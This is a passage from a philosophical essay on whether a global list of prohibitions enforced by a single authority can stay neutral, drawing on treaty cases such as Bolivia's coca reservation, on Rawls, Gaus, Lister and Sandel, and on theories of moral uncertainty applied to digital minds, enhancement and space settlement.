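In 2006 Evo Morales, the leader of a coca growers' union, became Bolivia's president. In 2009 his government proposed an amendment to delete the convention's duty to abolish coca chewing. The amendment would have taken effect automatically if no country had objected within 18 months, but the United States and more than a dozen others objected. Bolivia then withdrew from the convention, effective January 2012, and applied to rejoin with a reservation that allowed traditional uses of the leaf on its own territory. Blocking its return would have required objections from a third of the members, or more than 60 countries. Only 15 objected, and Bolivia rejoined in 2013.

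About as many governments opposed Bolivia's reservation as had opposed its amendment. The amendment failed because a handful of objections could stop it, while the reservation succeeded because only a large bloc could. The amendment would also have changed the rule for everyone, whereas the reservation changed it only for Bolivia, so governments that cared mainly about their own drug laws had less reason to fight the reservation.

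The ban remains for other countries. The World Health Organization reviewed the coca leaf's status in 2025 at Bolivia's request, with support from Colombia. That December, its expert committee recommended keeping the leaf in the strictest general schedule, largely because cocaine is so easy to extract from it. This reason has little to do with whether chewing the leaf harms anyone. People might make a similar argument for banning digital minds or space settlement, that even a harmless version is too close to a dangerous one.

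### How far the comparison carries over

Where a ban failed, people who wanted to do the act stayed free to do it, and the ban's supporters could bind only themselves, which fits the asymmetry between permissive and restrictive value systems. But in both the cloning talks and the Rome Statute negotiations, the argument over a contested ban also damaged a ban with far wider support. A group that insists on adding its own ban to a global list may therefore lose that ban and weaken the rest of the list.

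The two imposed bans could last a long time without anyone intending it. Members could change them only with a large majority or almost no objections, so a minority could keep them in place, as Hovi and Sprinz's example of the sanctions on Iraq suggests. Yet neither ban broke up its treaty. Norway could object, Japan could leave, and Bolivia left and rejoined. These ways out weakened the bans but gave the losing side a reason to tolerate the system.

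A narrow enforcer would close most of those ways out. Nobody could withdraw from its list, and it would soon detect a research permit used to disguise a forbidden practice. An imposed ban would therefore stop more of the practice than the whaling moratorium did, and its opponents would have much more reason to block the arrangement beforehand. Leaving a ban off would also be more serious than it is in a treaty, because the enforcer might forbid other ways of discouraging the practice. The United States pushed Japan to drop its objection to the moratorium by threatening Japan's fishing industry, and a broad rule against extortion could prohibit that kind of pressure. Each side therefore probably has more to lose than it would under a treaty.

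It's also hard to infer moral convictions from what governments do. India's case against nuclear weapons was mixed with worries about its own insurgencies. Norway voted against a declaration on cloning although it opposed cloning in every form. Morales defended an ancient custom that was also the livelihood of his political base. A state may contain several value systems, and most value systems span many states. If representatives of faiths and philosophies negotiated a list directly, they might be more stubborn than diplomats, who can give up a principle in exchange for fishing rights. They might also have fewer commercial interests to protect.

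These six cases are also not a random sample. They are famous because the disputes were long and well documented, and a selection that included the failed campaign for a UN ban on defaming religions might look different. The most important omissions are contested bans that won so completely that hardly anyone remembers the contest. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Britain used treaties, money and its navy to press other countries to give up the Atlantic slave trade. Brazil signed a treaty in 1826 but largely ignored its own ban until 1850, when British warships entered its ports and its government finally suppressed the trade. In 1840 the campaign would have looked like a foreign moral crusade that met with evasion and resentment, much as the coca ban later looked to Bolivians, but today the ban on the slave trade would be among the first entries on anyone's list.

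## Can a list limited to uncontested bans be neutral?

A prohibition list that required unanimity in 1840 would have left out slavery, because slaveholding states would have refused to ban it. Its drafters could still have called it neutral, since they hadn't judged slavery right or wrong and had let each country decide. Supporters of a short list today could say the same about digital minds, enhancement and expansion. Whether they would be right depends partly on what "neutral" means.

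### Neutral reasons and neutral results

A rule is neutral in its justification if the reasons given for it do not assume that one value system is better than another. It is neutral in its effect if it does not help some value systems thrive at the expense of others. A ban on loud noise at night is neutral in its justification, since everyone needs sleep, but not in its effect, because it would burden a religion that holds noisy ceremonies at midnight.

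In *Political Liberalism* (2005; first published 1993), John Rawls abandons neutrality of effect as impracticable. Any lasting constitution influences which beliefs survive and gain followers, and Rawls thought trying to cancel this influence was futile. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals will die out in a free society, even if nobody there wishes it harm. Patten adds in *Liberal Neutrality* that almost no policy would pass a test of neutral effects. Even basic liberties would fail, because it is harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep members who are legally free to leave.

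No prohibition list could pass this test either. If the list allows enhancement, communities that practice it may outgrow the rest, and if it bans enhancement, transhumanists cannot live as they want anywhere. The parties could try to compensate the losers, for example by reserving a fixed share of space for communities that reject digital minds. That would help people who only want to live among others like themselves, but not people who want a universe without digital minds.

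Supporters of a short list can therefore claim only neutrality of justification, meaning that their reasons for the list favor no value system. This is easier to achieve, perhaps too easy. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official because citizens will then respect the state more, not because they think the religion is true. Their reason favors no religion, yet most people would call the result plainly biased. A global enforcer could likewise adopt the moral code of the world's largest faith because more people would then obey it.

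Patten therefore proposes another standard, "neutrality of treatment", which requires a state to be equally accommodating to rival ways of life, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a game. The town has still treated the two groups neutrally, because it gave them the same rights to the field.

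The default of permission resembles the open field, since anyone may create digital minds and anyone may decline to. But the cricketers only want to play cricket, while people who want to ban digital minds everywhere are more like residents who believe that softball kills somebody every time it is played. An equal right to use the field does not address their objection. Patten would not extend neutrality to values that are hostile to other people's self-determination, meaning their chance to pursue the way of life they actually value. This seems a fair answer to someone who merely dislikes other people's enhancements. Someone who wants to stop the torture of digital minds, however, may be defending the minds' own self-determination. Whether that complaint deserves a hearing depends on whether digital minds matter morally, and the list was supposed to leave that question open.

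### When the fallback is no law

An argument by the philosopher Gerald Gaus could support a short list, though he was writing about ordinary states and mostly about property and taxes. In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (2010), Gaus argues from respect for people as free and equal that a state may coerce them only through laws that every member of the public has good reason to accept. If a proposed law fails this test, the fallback is to have no law on the matter.

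People do not have to agree on which law is best. Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, reproduces an example of Gaus's with four people and four rival laws:

| Person | Laws better than no law, best first | Laws worse than no law |
|---|---|---|
| Alf | A, B, C | D |
| Betty | B, A, D | C |
| Charlie | C, A, B, D | None |
| Doris | D, A, B | C |

Law C fails because Betty and Doris would rather have no law, and law D fails because Alf would too. All four people prefer either A or B to no law, so both are eligible, and a vote or another reasonable procedure can choose between them. If A wins, Betty does not get her favorite, but she still has reason to accept the result.

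Each person counts coercion against a law, so the more coercive a law is, the more likely someone is to think it worse than no law. The people who mind coercion most therefore set the limits for everyone. Gaus concludes that many kinds of liberal state could pass the test, including fairly egalitarian ones but not socialist ones. Overall, though, the argument favors classical liberalism, with its strong property rights and smaller state.

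Gaus's test could add bans to the prohibition list that some people would never have proposed, as long as everyone thought them better than no ban. The compromise in the cloning talks would still have failed the test, because some governments apparently thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone was worse than no treaty.

The test also provides a moral defense of the permissive side's advantage. People who want few bans do well because no one may impose a rule on them that they have good reason to reject, and this protection applies to everyone. For Gaus, an objection must rest on a reason the person actually has, so one voiced out of spite or confusion does not count. Deciding whose objections are reasonable is a large, separate problem.

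### Which option counts as doing nothing?

The political theorist Andrew Lister, one of Gaus's main critics, points out in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* (2010) that a unanimity rule needs a default for cases where people disagree, and that reasonable people will probably disagree about the default too. If every use of power must be acceptable to everyone, the default should have to be as well. Neither permission nor prohibition would meet that standard, as in the Occupy camp's dispute over smoking.

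Someone could exempt the default from the test, but the philosopher David Estlund, whose theory of democracy Lister is discussing, thinks exempting a principle from its own standard would be dogmatic. Estlund accepts that a theory of this kind must at some point claim that its basic principle is true, not only that everyone can accept it. By the same reasoning, supporters of a short list would have to claim that permission is the right default, which is a moral position that many people with restrictive values reject.

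It can also be unclear which option is the inactive one. Lister reports the egalitarian argument that a state that does not tax the rich to help the poor still uses force, because it keeps everyone else off the rich person's property. Boettcher, in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, thinks this makes Gaus's kind of test impossible to satisfy in some important cases. Some citizens will say that labor laws are needlessly coercive, and others that without them employers can coerce workers. Each side then has a reason to reject the other's rules, so no system of property passes the test.

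The same problem would arise in space. If the enforcer had no rule about expansion, anyone could land on any planet, including one that other people had already settled. If it protected the first arrivals, it would be using force against everyone who came later. Permission to settle is worth much less without that protection, so "leaving expansion alone" would probably include a good deal of coercion.

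### Murder and abortion

Lister's most damaging objection is that the result depends on how people divide the questions. Suppose they vote separately on a law against murder and a law against abortion. Everyone has reason to accept the murder law, but some reasonable people reject the abortion law, so it fails and abortion stays legal.

Now suppose they treat abortion as part of a single question about the scope of murder. The options are a broad law that covers some abortions, a narrow law that covers none, and no law against murder. Both laws are much better than none, so both are eligible, and a majority may choose the broad one. The ban on those abortions was illegitimate when abortion was a separate question, but it is now legitimate even though nobody's moral views have changed.

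Whether a prohibition list covers the torture of digital minds can depend on how its drafters frame the question. If they considered that ban separately, one objection would keep it off the list. If they instead asked how widely to define torture, and the only alternative was no ban on torture at all, almost everyone would accept even the widest definition, which would include digital minds.

One remedy is to require a justification for each additional piece of coercion. The broad murder law would then be justified only if everyone preferred it to the narrow law as well as to anarchy. Gaus rejects this requirement. Lister notes that the more finely people measure coercion, the closer the most libertarian reasonable citizen comes to being a dictator.

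Another remedy is to split every package into its smallest parts. Lister gives the example of a package that protects property and also pays for high culture, such as opera. Nobody would give up property rights to avoid paying for opera, so the opera subsidy passes as part of the package but fails when judged separately.

But some issues can't be judged separately. A person may think property rights are fair only if the poor also get help, so she can't say whether property rights are better than nothing until she knows about the help. Gaus proposes treating two issues as separate only if all reasonable people see them as separate. This could have a surprising result for the prohibition list. Suppose one group will accept the ban on force across borders only if the enforcer also stops the torture of digital minds. A second group dislikes the ban on torture because enforcing it means searching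 computers, but would accept it to get peace.

| Bans on the list | First group, compared with neither ban | Second group, compared with neither ban |
|---|---|---|
| Force only | Worse | Better |
| Torture of digital minds only | Better | Worse |
| Both | Better | Better |

Only the package with both bans passes. The argument usually favors fewer bans, but here it leads to a contested ban being listed because one group regards the two matters as connected. This gives every group a reason to claim that its views are connected in whatever way suits it. In theory only sincere connections count, but negotiators would find it hard to identify them.

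### Excluding disputed reasons instead of disputed laws

Lister's solution is to apply the unanimity test to the reasons for a decision, not to the decision itself. If some reasonable people cannot accept a reason, the default is to leave that reason out of the discussion rather than to do without a law. People then decide based on the remaining reasons, and may adopt a law even though they disagree about how to weigh those reasons.

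If arguments for and against a ban had to rest on reasons nearly everyone accepts, supporters of a ban on creating digital minds could not appeal to the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. They could still urge caution because pain is bad and it is hard to tell whether a computer feels any. The same rule would exclude some permissive arguments. Transhumanists could not defend enhancement by saying that humanity's purpose is to become something greater, though they could point to longer and healthier lives.

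This approach treats the two sides more evenly than a rule that always defaults to permission, since the group that wants a ban no longer loses automatically. But it gives up the main attraction of a short list, because people could be under a permanent global ban they think is mistaken when others weigh the shared reasons differently. Lister accepts this kind of imposition within a state. A country can repeal a bad law after the next election, but under Neyman's proposal, for instance, one power could block the repeal of a ban.

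Religious groups may also object that this version of neutrality is biased against them. A secular utilitarian can usually state a case against digital suffering in terms that other people share, but a believer might have to replace her real objection to enhancement with a secular argument she finds much weaker. She could reasonably prefer Gaus's version, in which her faith can at least give her grounds for rejecting a law. Lister also concedes that his approach would let a state promote some ideals of the good life over others, if those ideals appealed to shared values.

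### Can people set a moral question aside?

Both versions ask people to leave some of their moral convictions out of politics. In a review also titled *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher Michael Sandel (1994) argues that this is not always reasonable, and that whether it is reasonable depends partly on which convictions are true.

Sandel gives the example of a government that says it takes no position on when human life begins and so lets each woman decide whether to have an abortion. If an early fetus differs morally from a child, that policy is sensible. If the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equal to murder, the government is allowing about 1.5 million killings a year, by Sandel's figure for the United States, for the sake of toleration and women's equality. It would then need the kind of argument that people use to justify a war. Sandel thinks there is a good case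 for abortion rights, but that anyone who makes it has to argue that the Catholic view is mistaken.

Rawls replies that political values can settle such questions without settling the theology. On his account, Catholics who lose a fair vote on the right to abortion can keep arguing against it and need never exercise it themselves. But they should not resist it by force, because that would impose a doctrine that other citizens reasonably reject. Supporters of a short list would say much the same to people who oppose digital minds. Both they and Rawls assume that the fetus or the digital mind is not a victim whom others may defend by force.

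Sandel's other example is the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas defended "popular sovereignty", under which the settlers of each western territory would decide whether to allow slavery. He argued that the national government should stay neutral because Americans were bound to disagree about the morality of slavery, and that taking sides risked civil war. Lincoln answered that neutrality made sense only if slavery was not a serious wrong. If it was, he said, Douglas "cannot say people have a right to do wrong."

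Permission by default closely resembles popular sovereignty. Under both, each community decides for itself, the common authority takes no position, and the main argument is that this keeps the peace. The similarity suggests that someone can sincerely refuse to take a side and still produce a policy that is defensible only if one side is right, though it does not prove that creating digital minds or enhancing children is wrong.

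Rawls denied that his view would have led him to side with Douglas. Slavery violates the equal basic liberties that any reasonable political view protects, he wrote, so Lincoln's position was reasonable and Douglas's was not. Sandel had anticipated a similar argument. He thought it worked for modern Americans, whose political culture the Civil War and the civil rights movement had shaped, but not for Americans in 1858, when the Constitution accommodated slavery and the Supreme Court had just ruled that Black Americans were not citizens. Rawls answered that political principles are moral ideas and do not depend on a country's existing institutions.

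Rawls seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange about slavery, since enslaved people were owed equal liberty whatever the Supreme Court ruled. But the principle of equal liberty rules out slavery only if enslaved people count among those who are owed it, and many of slavery's defenders refused to count them. Digital minds raise the same difficulty, which nobody has resolved in their case. Everyone could agree to protect the basic liberties of all persons and still disagree about whether a data center contains a million persons.

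### Is silence permission?

The drafters might say nothing about disputed acts to avoid approving of them. International lawyers have argued for a century about what such silence means.

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court wrote, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

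Lawyers often cite the *Lotus* case for the principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. But under the same judgment, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule allows it. So even in this classic case, permission by default did not extend to acts that intrude on others. Governments also later rejected the specific result, which let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. Under the modern law of the sea, only the ship's own country or the accused officer's country may prosecute in such cases.

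After Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". In 2010 the court answered that the declaration did not violate international law, because no rule prohibited it. Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but wrote separately to criticize its reasoning, which he traced to the *Lotus* case and called an "old, tired view of international law". He thought the law might forbid an act, allow it, or be deliberately silent about it. He also suggested that there could be degrees of non-prohibition, ranging from merely tolerated to desirable.

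People drafting a prohibition list could use Simma's distinction to state that the enforcer only tolerates the creation of digital minds, much as the Rome conference disclaimed any effect on national death penalty laws. This would make little difference in practice, because the enforcer would still stop an army that set out to destroy a neighbor's data centers.

### Why forbidding may need more justification

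Supporters of a short list can still reply, with good reason, that forbidding an act is morally different from not forbidding it, because someone who uses force has to justify it and someone who holds back usually does not. The philosopher Stanley Benn, whose work Gaus draws on, imagined a man named Alan who sits on a beach splitting pebbles. A passerby, Betty, may ask what he is doing, but he doesn't owe her a justification, whereas she would owe him one if she handcuffed him to make him stop. On this view, people who want a ban have to argue for it first, and this requirement is not biased against them.

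The reply is especially strong against a global enforcer. Boettcher argues that political decisions need a justification all citizens can accept, because people cannot easily opt out of their state, its laws rest on force, and citizens have no higher authority to appeal to. All three conditions would be truer of a narrow enforcer than of any existing state, since nobody could emigrate to escape its rules.

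However, this argument defends favoring liberty and does not show that the list is neutral. Gaus acknowledges that the presumption in favor of liberty itself needs an argument. Some value systems give at least as much weight to protecting victims as to leaving people free, and their adherents would not accept that they always bear the burden of proof. Patten thinks one can coherently be neutral for reasons that are not themselves neutral, and he bases his own account on the value of self-determination. Supporters of a short list could similarly admit that they put a high value on freedom from coercion, and argue that this value is a better basis for a common authority than any religion or philosophy of the good life.

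That argument works better for some disputes than for others. It is strongest for adults who want to enhance themselves, since they resemble Alan and his pebbles, at least until their choices pressure everyone else to do the same. It is weaker for heritable enhancement, because the parents' choice also affects their descendants. In the dispute over expansion, it applies better to exploring an empty planet than to fencing it off from others.

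The presumption against coercion is weakest for digital minds. If the minds feel nothing, a ban on creating them interferes with people who are harming no one. If they can suffer and want to be free, their owner is the one using coercion, and an enforcer that stopped the abuse would be acting as it does when it stops an invasion. The presumption does not settle which is true. It also leaves open how likely or how terrible a harm must be to justify a ban, and people who think an act might be catastrophic will not want to wait for proof.

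## Does moral uncertainty favor bans that a major tradition thinks prevent catastrophe?

Some philosophers think people should guard against moral mistakes even when they think they are probably right, which is called moral hedging. Homeowners do something similar when they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, because the premium is small and a fire could ruin them. Someone who thinks creating digital minds is probably harmless, but gives some credence to the view that it would be a catastrophe, might support a ban as a precaution. If moral hedging is sound, people with permissive values have a reason to accept some bans they think are probably mistaken, and a contested ban might belong on the list.

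### Choosing without knowing which morality is right

The simplest way to handle moral uncertainty is to follow the moral theory one finds most plausible. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows that the result can depend on how people count theories. In its example, Sophie has 40% credence in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten and 60% in utilitarianism, which requires it, so on this approach she should kill. She then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each of them 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the one she finds most plausible, although she is still 60% confident that killing is right.

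Sophie could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, but that rule ignores how much is at stake. Another character, Susan, has three options and thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters and that it doesn't. One option is fine if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. Susan knows the third option can't be the best, but it seems the sensible choice because she risks doing something terrible with either of the others.

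MacAskill and his coauthors therefore recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Each theory gives an option a score for how strong the reasons in its favor are. To find the expected choiceworthiness *EC* of an option *A*, one multiplies the score *V<sub>i</sub>* from each theory by one's credence *p<sub>i</sub>* in that theory, and adds up the results:

*EC*(*A*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + … + *p<sub>n</sub>V<sub>n</sub>*(*A*)

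Decision theorists already treat uncertainty about facts this way. Moral truths, if there are any, may hold necessarily, but we can still assign probabilities to moral claims. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

Another of the book's arguments applies to digital minds. Suppose Sophie is sure she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if her decision depended on which it was. People who hesitate to delete a computer program may be in the same position, unsure whether it feels anything or whether what it feels matters.

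### A ban that wins and then loses

Suppose that a ban on the mass creation of digital minds scores 0 on every moral view, while permission scores −100 on the view that it is a catastrophe and +10 on the view that it is mildly good. With 20% credence in the first view and 80% in the second, permission scores 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12. The ban wins, even though the person doing the calculation thinks it is probably a mistake. Moving 10 percentage points of credence from the "mildly good" view to one on which the new minds' lives would be enormously valuable could reverse the result.

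| View of permission | Score | Credence at first | Credence after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −100 | 20% | 20% |
| Mildly good | +10 | 80% | 70% |
| Enormously good | +200 | 0% | 10% |
| **Expected choiceworthiness of permission** | | **−12** | **+7** |

Permission now wins, even though the fear of catastrophe is as strong as before. In the original case, the ban would have won with any credence in catastrophe above one in eleven, or about 9%. But moving a little more than 6 percentage points of credence to the view that the practice is enormously good cancels the ban's advantage.

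Hedging therefore supports a ban only when the feared losses lie mostly on one side. In the disputes over enhancement, expansion and the creation of digital minds, they lie on both sides, because some people think a permanent ban would itself be a catastrophe. A ban on torturing digital minds is a better candidate, because hardly anyone thinks the world would lose something precious if nobody could do it. The main fear about this ban is that its enforcer would search every computer, and the weight that fear deserves depends on how intrusive the searches would have to be.

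Scoring the ban at 0 also overstates its value, since forcing a rule on people who reject it does moral harm. In the original case, where permission scores −12, the ban would still win if that harm lowered its score to −5, but it would lose if the harm lowered its score to −15.

### Wrong laws and missing laws

*Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt 2024) asks roughly how large those downsides are. It examines the principle, which Gaus and others defend, that governments may enforce only laws they can justify to every reasonable person, and asks whether someone unsure about morality should want governments to follow it as a rule. A rule can be worth following even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. For instance, a utilitarian might think torture justified in some extremely rare emergency and still want governments never to torture, because they would so often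 misjudge whether they faced one.

One argument for the principle is that a government that drops every law a reasonable person rejects will never enforce a wrong one, as long as at least one reasonable person is right about each law. Barrett and Schmidt reply that this argument covers only one kind of mistake, enforcing a law that is morally unjustified, which they call a "moral false positive". It leaves out the "moral false negative", which is failing to enforce a law that is justified. Requiring everyone's agreement reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the principle's defenders must show that false positives are usually more likely or more serious.

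Barrett and Schmidt give four reasons for this. When reasonable people reject a law, their objection is some evidence that the law is wrong. The philosophers who defend the principle might also be right that imposing a law on people who reject it is disrespectful, or that it undermines trust and stability. According to other theories this doesn't matter, but no plausible theory implies that imposing laws on people who reject them is good, so even modest credence in the principle counts against such laws. Similarly, coercion needs a special justification according to many theories, and no plausible theory implies that refraining from coercion needs one.

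The remaining consideration is that the principle can set a low bar, as Gaus's test does, and pass any law that everyone considers better than nothing. Fewer good laws then fail, and any law that does fail is one that somebody reasonable thinks is terrible. Barrett and Schmidt illustrate the low bar with two people and four options:

| Option | First person's judgment | Second person's judgment |
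|---|---|---|
| No law at all | A disaster | A disaster |
| Compromise law | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| First person's preferred law | Excellent | A disaster |
| Second person's preferred law | A disaster | Excellent |

If a law had to be everyone's first choice, there would be no law, which both people consider disastrous. With the low bar, the government can enforce the compromise. Someone hedging between the two moral views, with about 50% credence in each, would probably also choose the compromise, for the same reason that Susan chose the option that was slightly wrong either way.

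The example works because both people dread having no law. They might feel this way about engineered pandemics, but the list would ban those anyway. In the dispute over enhancement, transhumanists want no law, so they have no reason to compromise.

### When a missing law might be a disaster

Barrett and Schmidt next ask whether the four considerations are strong enough to make the principle a strict rule. A strict rule faces a difficulty when some reasonable people reject a law but others think that going without it would be a moral disaster. With enough credence in the latter view, enforcing the law can have higher expected choiceworthiness than not enforcing it.

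Such cases could be rare. Something very bad is usually bad for many reasons, so people with different moral views tend to recognize it. No reasonable person rejects the laws that keep basic order and prevent mass killing. This is also a good argument that a short prohibition list would cover the worst dangers.

Barrett and Schmidt think the argument fails too often to rely on. Their example is a tax on meat. Suppose someone is confident that animal suffering matters, that the tax would greatly reduce it, and that the tax would do little moral harm if she turned out to be wrong. Other reasonable people reject the tax because they believe animals have no moral status and find it unbearably moralizing. Not having the tax may then be a greater moral risk than imposing it. Opponents might accept a small tax, but if laws protecting animals became stricter and stricter, at some point people who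 think animals don't matter would find them worse than no law, while someone with enough credence that animals do matter would still favor them.

The failures arise when people disagree about whether something matters *at all*, rather than how much weight it should get. Barrett and Schmidt's other examples are people in distant countries and future generations. In each case the number of possible victims is enormous, so even moderate credence that they matter can decide the result. Digital minds fit this pattern closely.

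The principle could remain a strict rule if anyone who denied that animals matter counted as unreasonable. Barrett and Schmidt reject this, since serious philosophers hold that view and might be right. On a milder version, reasonable people must be at least somewhat unsure. They argue that someone with only 5% credence that factory farming is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. But this follows only for people who weigh credences against stakes. Many people act on the view they find most plausible, and excluding them all from the public would leave mostly academic philosophers.

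They conclude that public justification should be a weighty principle that can yield when the stakes are high. Its weight should depend on how many reasonable people object and how strongly. The objection to a law is much stronger when half the population considers it monstrous than when a few people find it slightly worse than having no law. They also see no basis in moral uncertainty for Lister's proposal to exclude reasons that some people don't share, because excluding those reasons amounts to giving them no credence.

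Barrett and Schmidt are writing about governments, but a global enforcer would make some mistaken bans worse, since people could neither move away from them nor easily repeal them. They also argue that objections from people who have to live under a law deserve more weight than objections from outsiders. Everyone would have to live under a global list, so every objection to it would get this extra weight. However, some failures to ban something would be just as permanent, such as allowing the creation of a billion suffering minds. Mistaken bans would do much less harm if they expired.

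### Where do the numbers come from?

Every result so far depends on putting scores from different moral theories on a single scale, and it's unclear what could justify this. Utilitarians think it wrong *not* to kill one person to save fifty, while people who put rights first think it wrong to kill the one. Neither theory includes a way to tell which wrong is greater. In the original example, if the "mildly good" view belonged at +100, permission would score +60 instead of −12, so someone could get the answer they wanted by choosing the units.

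MacAskill and his coauthors reply that people can often make such comparisons. They imagine someone who used to give her family's welfare extra weight and now suspects that everyone's counts equally. It would be very odd for her to conclude that a stranger's welfare might matter a million times as much as she had thought. Depending on why she changed her mind, she should either raise the weight she gives strangers to match her family's or lower her family's to match that of strangers. In their view, choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, and one universal scale applies to all theories. Two theories can rank every option identically and still differ because everything matters twice as much on one of them. Deciding how theories compare is then part of deciding which theories to believe, and they think people should do it as they do the rest of ethics, by consulting their intuitions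 about cases and more general arguments.

This reply seems fairly convincing when two views differ only about who counts. A person who knows how bad it is to torture a human can use that to judge how bad it is to torture a digital mind, if the digital mind matters equally and suffers as much. The reply is less convincing for enhancement. The Vatican fears that people will try to take the Creator's place, while transhumanists fear that humanity will never become what it could be, and there is no shared unit for comparing those losses.

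### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can also make a choice depend entirely on a very improbable view, a problem known as fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. He is 99% sure he should lie, but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. One percent of infinity is still infinity, so under this rule he should not lie, even if his credence in that theory were one in a trillion. Doug should also give some tiny credence to a theory on which *failing* to save the lives is infinitely wrong, and then expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

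MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that this problem is serious, but point out that anyone who gives some chance to an infinitely good heaven also faces it in ordinary decisions under factual uncertainty. They think nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolute prohibitions as a ranking, in which lying is worse than failing to save lives but by no particular amount.

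Very large but finite stakes cause a similar problem. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people every century. Even a one in 10<sup>18</sup> credence that their lives would be good and would count morally gives an expected value of 10<sup>20</sup> lives a century, roughly a billion times the number of humans who have ever lived. This weighs heavily against a permanent ban on digital minds, but an equally small credence that those minds would be miserable gives an equally large number in favor of the ban. The answer then depends on which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate that.

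The problem of fanaticism arises with tiny probabilities, so it does not discredit every case for a ban. A drafter with a 20% or even a 5% credence in catastrophe could reasonably take a serious moral view into account and still refuse to be moved by a chance of one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

### Giving each theory an equal say

If some theories can't be compared, MacAskill and his coauthors recommend variance normalization, which rescales the theories' scores so that each theory has influence only in proportion to the credence it gets. For each theory, the method subtracts the average score from every option's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a thousand therefore doesn't give it more influence.

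The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed giving each theory the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill and his coauthors show that this favors theories that sort acts only into allowed and forbidden over theories with many gradations. In one of their examples, a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying would stop a woman from lying to a murderer at her door to save her family. Restrictive value systems often contain absolute prohibitions, so the choice of method affects how much weight their bans receive.

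Variance normalization can eliminate hedging. If the only options are permission and a ban, each theory gives +1 to the option it ranks higher and −1 to the other, so the option with more credence wins. In the original example that is permission, by 80% to 20%. The book avoids this by measuring each theory's variance over a wide range of possible decisions. A view on which mass digital suffering is far worse than nearly anything else people do would then have a lot of influence over this ban and less over other matters.

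Adding a third option also changes the result. Suppose the enforcer could permit digital minds but ban mistreating them, and this option scores −20 on the catastrophe view and +9 on the mildly good view. The table gives each score before and after normalization over the three options.

| Option | Catastrophe view (20%) | Mildly good view (80%) | Expected, before | Expected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
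| Permit everything | −100 → −1.39 | +10 → +0.82 | −12 | +0.37 |
| Ban only mistreatment | −20 → +0.46 | +9 → +0.59 | +3.2 | +0.57 |
| Ban creation | 0 → +0.93 | 0 → −1.41 | 0 | −0.94 |

The compromise ranks first before and after normalization. The total ban drops from second to a distant last, so the case for it depended heavily on the assumption that −100 and +10 were in the same units.

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that methods which avoid comparing theories, including normalization, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to *every* theory the person finds at all plausible. People who settled a prohibition list one ban at a time would be making such a series of choices.

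### Letting the theories bargain

Another method, in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treats the problem as a negotiation inside one person's head. Each moral theory has an imaginary representative, whose influence depends on the person's credence in the theory. The method borrows a solution from the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, it picks the option that maximizes

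(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup>

where *u* is an option's score on each theory, *p* is the credence in that theory, and *d* is the score of the "disagreement point", the outcome if the representatives reach no deal. As with variance normalization, the units cancel out, so there is no need to compare stakes across theories.

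If permission and a ban are the only options, and each side would get its worst outcome without a deal, the method recommends a lottery with odds that match the credences. A person with 20% credence in catastrophe would give the ban a 20% chance. Few people would want to settle a permanent global ban this way, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the method's tendency to recommend lotteries against it. When a good compromise is available, the method usually selects it. In one of their examples, each theory scores its own favorite option at 1, the other theory's favorite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7, and the compromise wins at any credence between 30% and 70%. On the figures in the table above, banning only mistreatment wins even at 20% to 80%.

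That result depends on the disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that it is unclear what this should be when the bargaining is only a metaphor. If no deal means that everything is permitted, the "mildly good" representative already has its best outcome and no reason to make a deal, so everything stays permitted. If no deal means a total ban, the "catastrophe" representative has no reason to make a deal either, and the ban stays. The default can therefore favor one side when a single impartial person deliberates, just as it does in a real negotiation.

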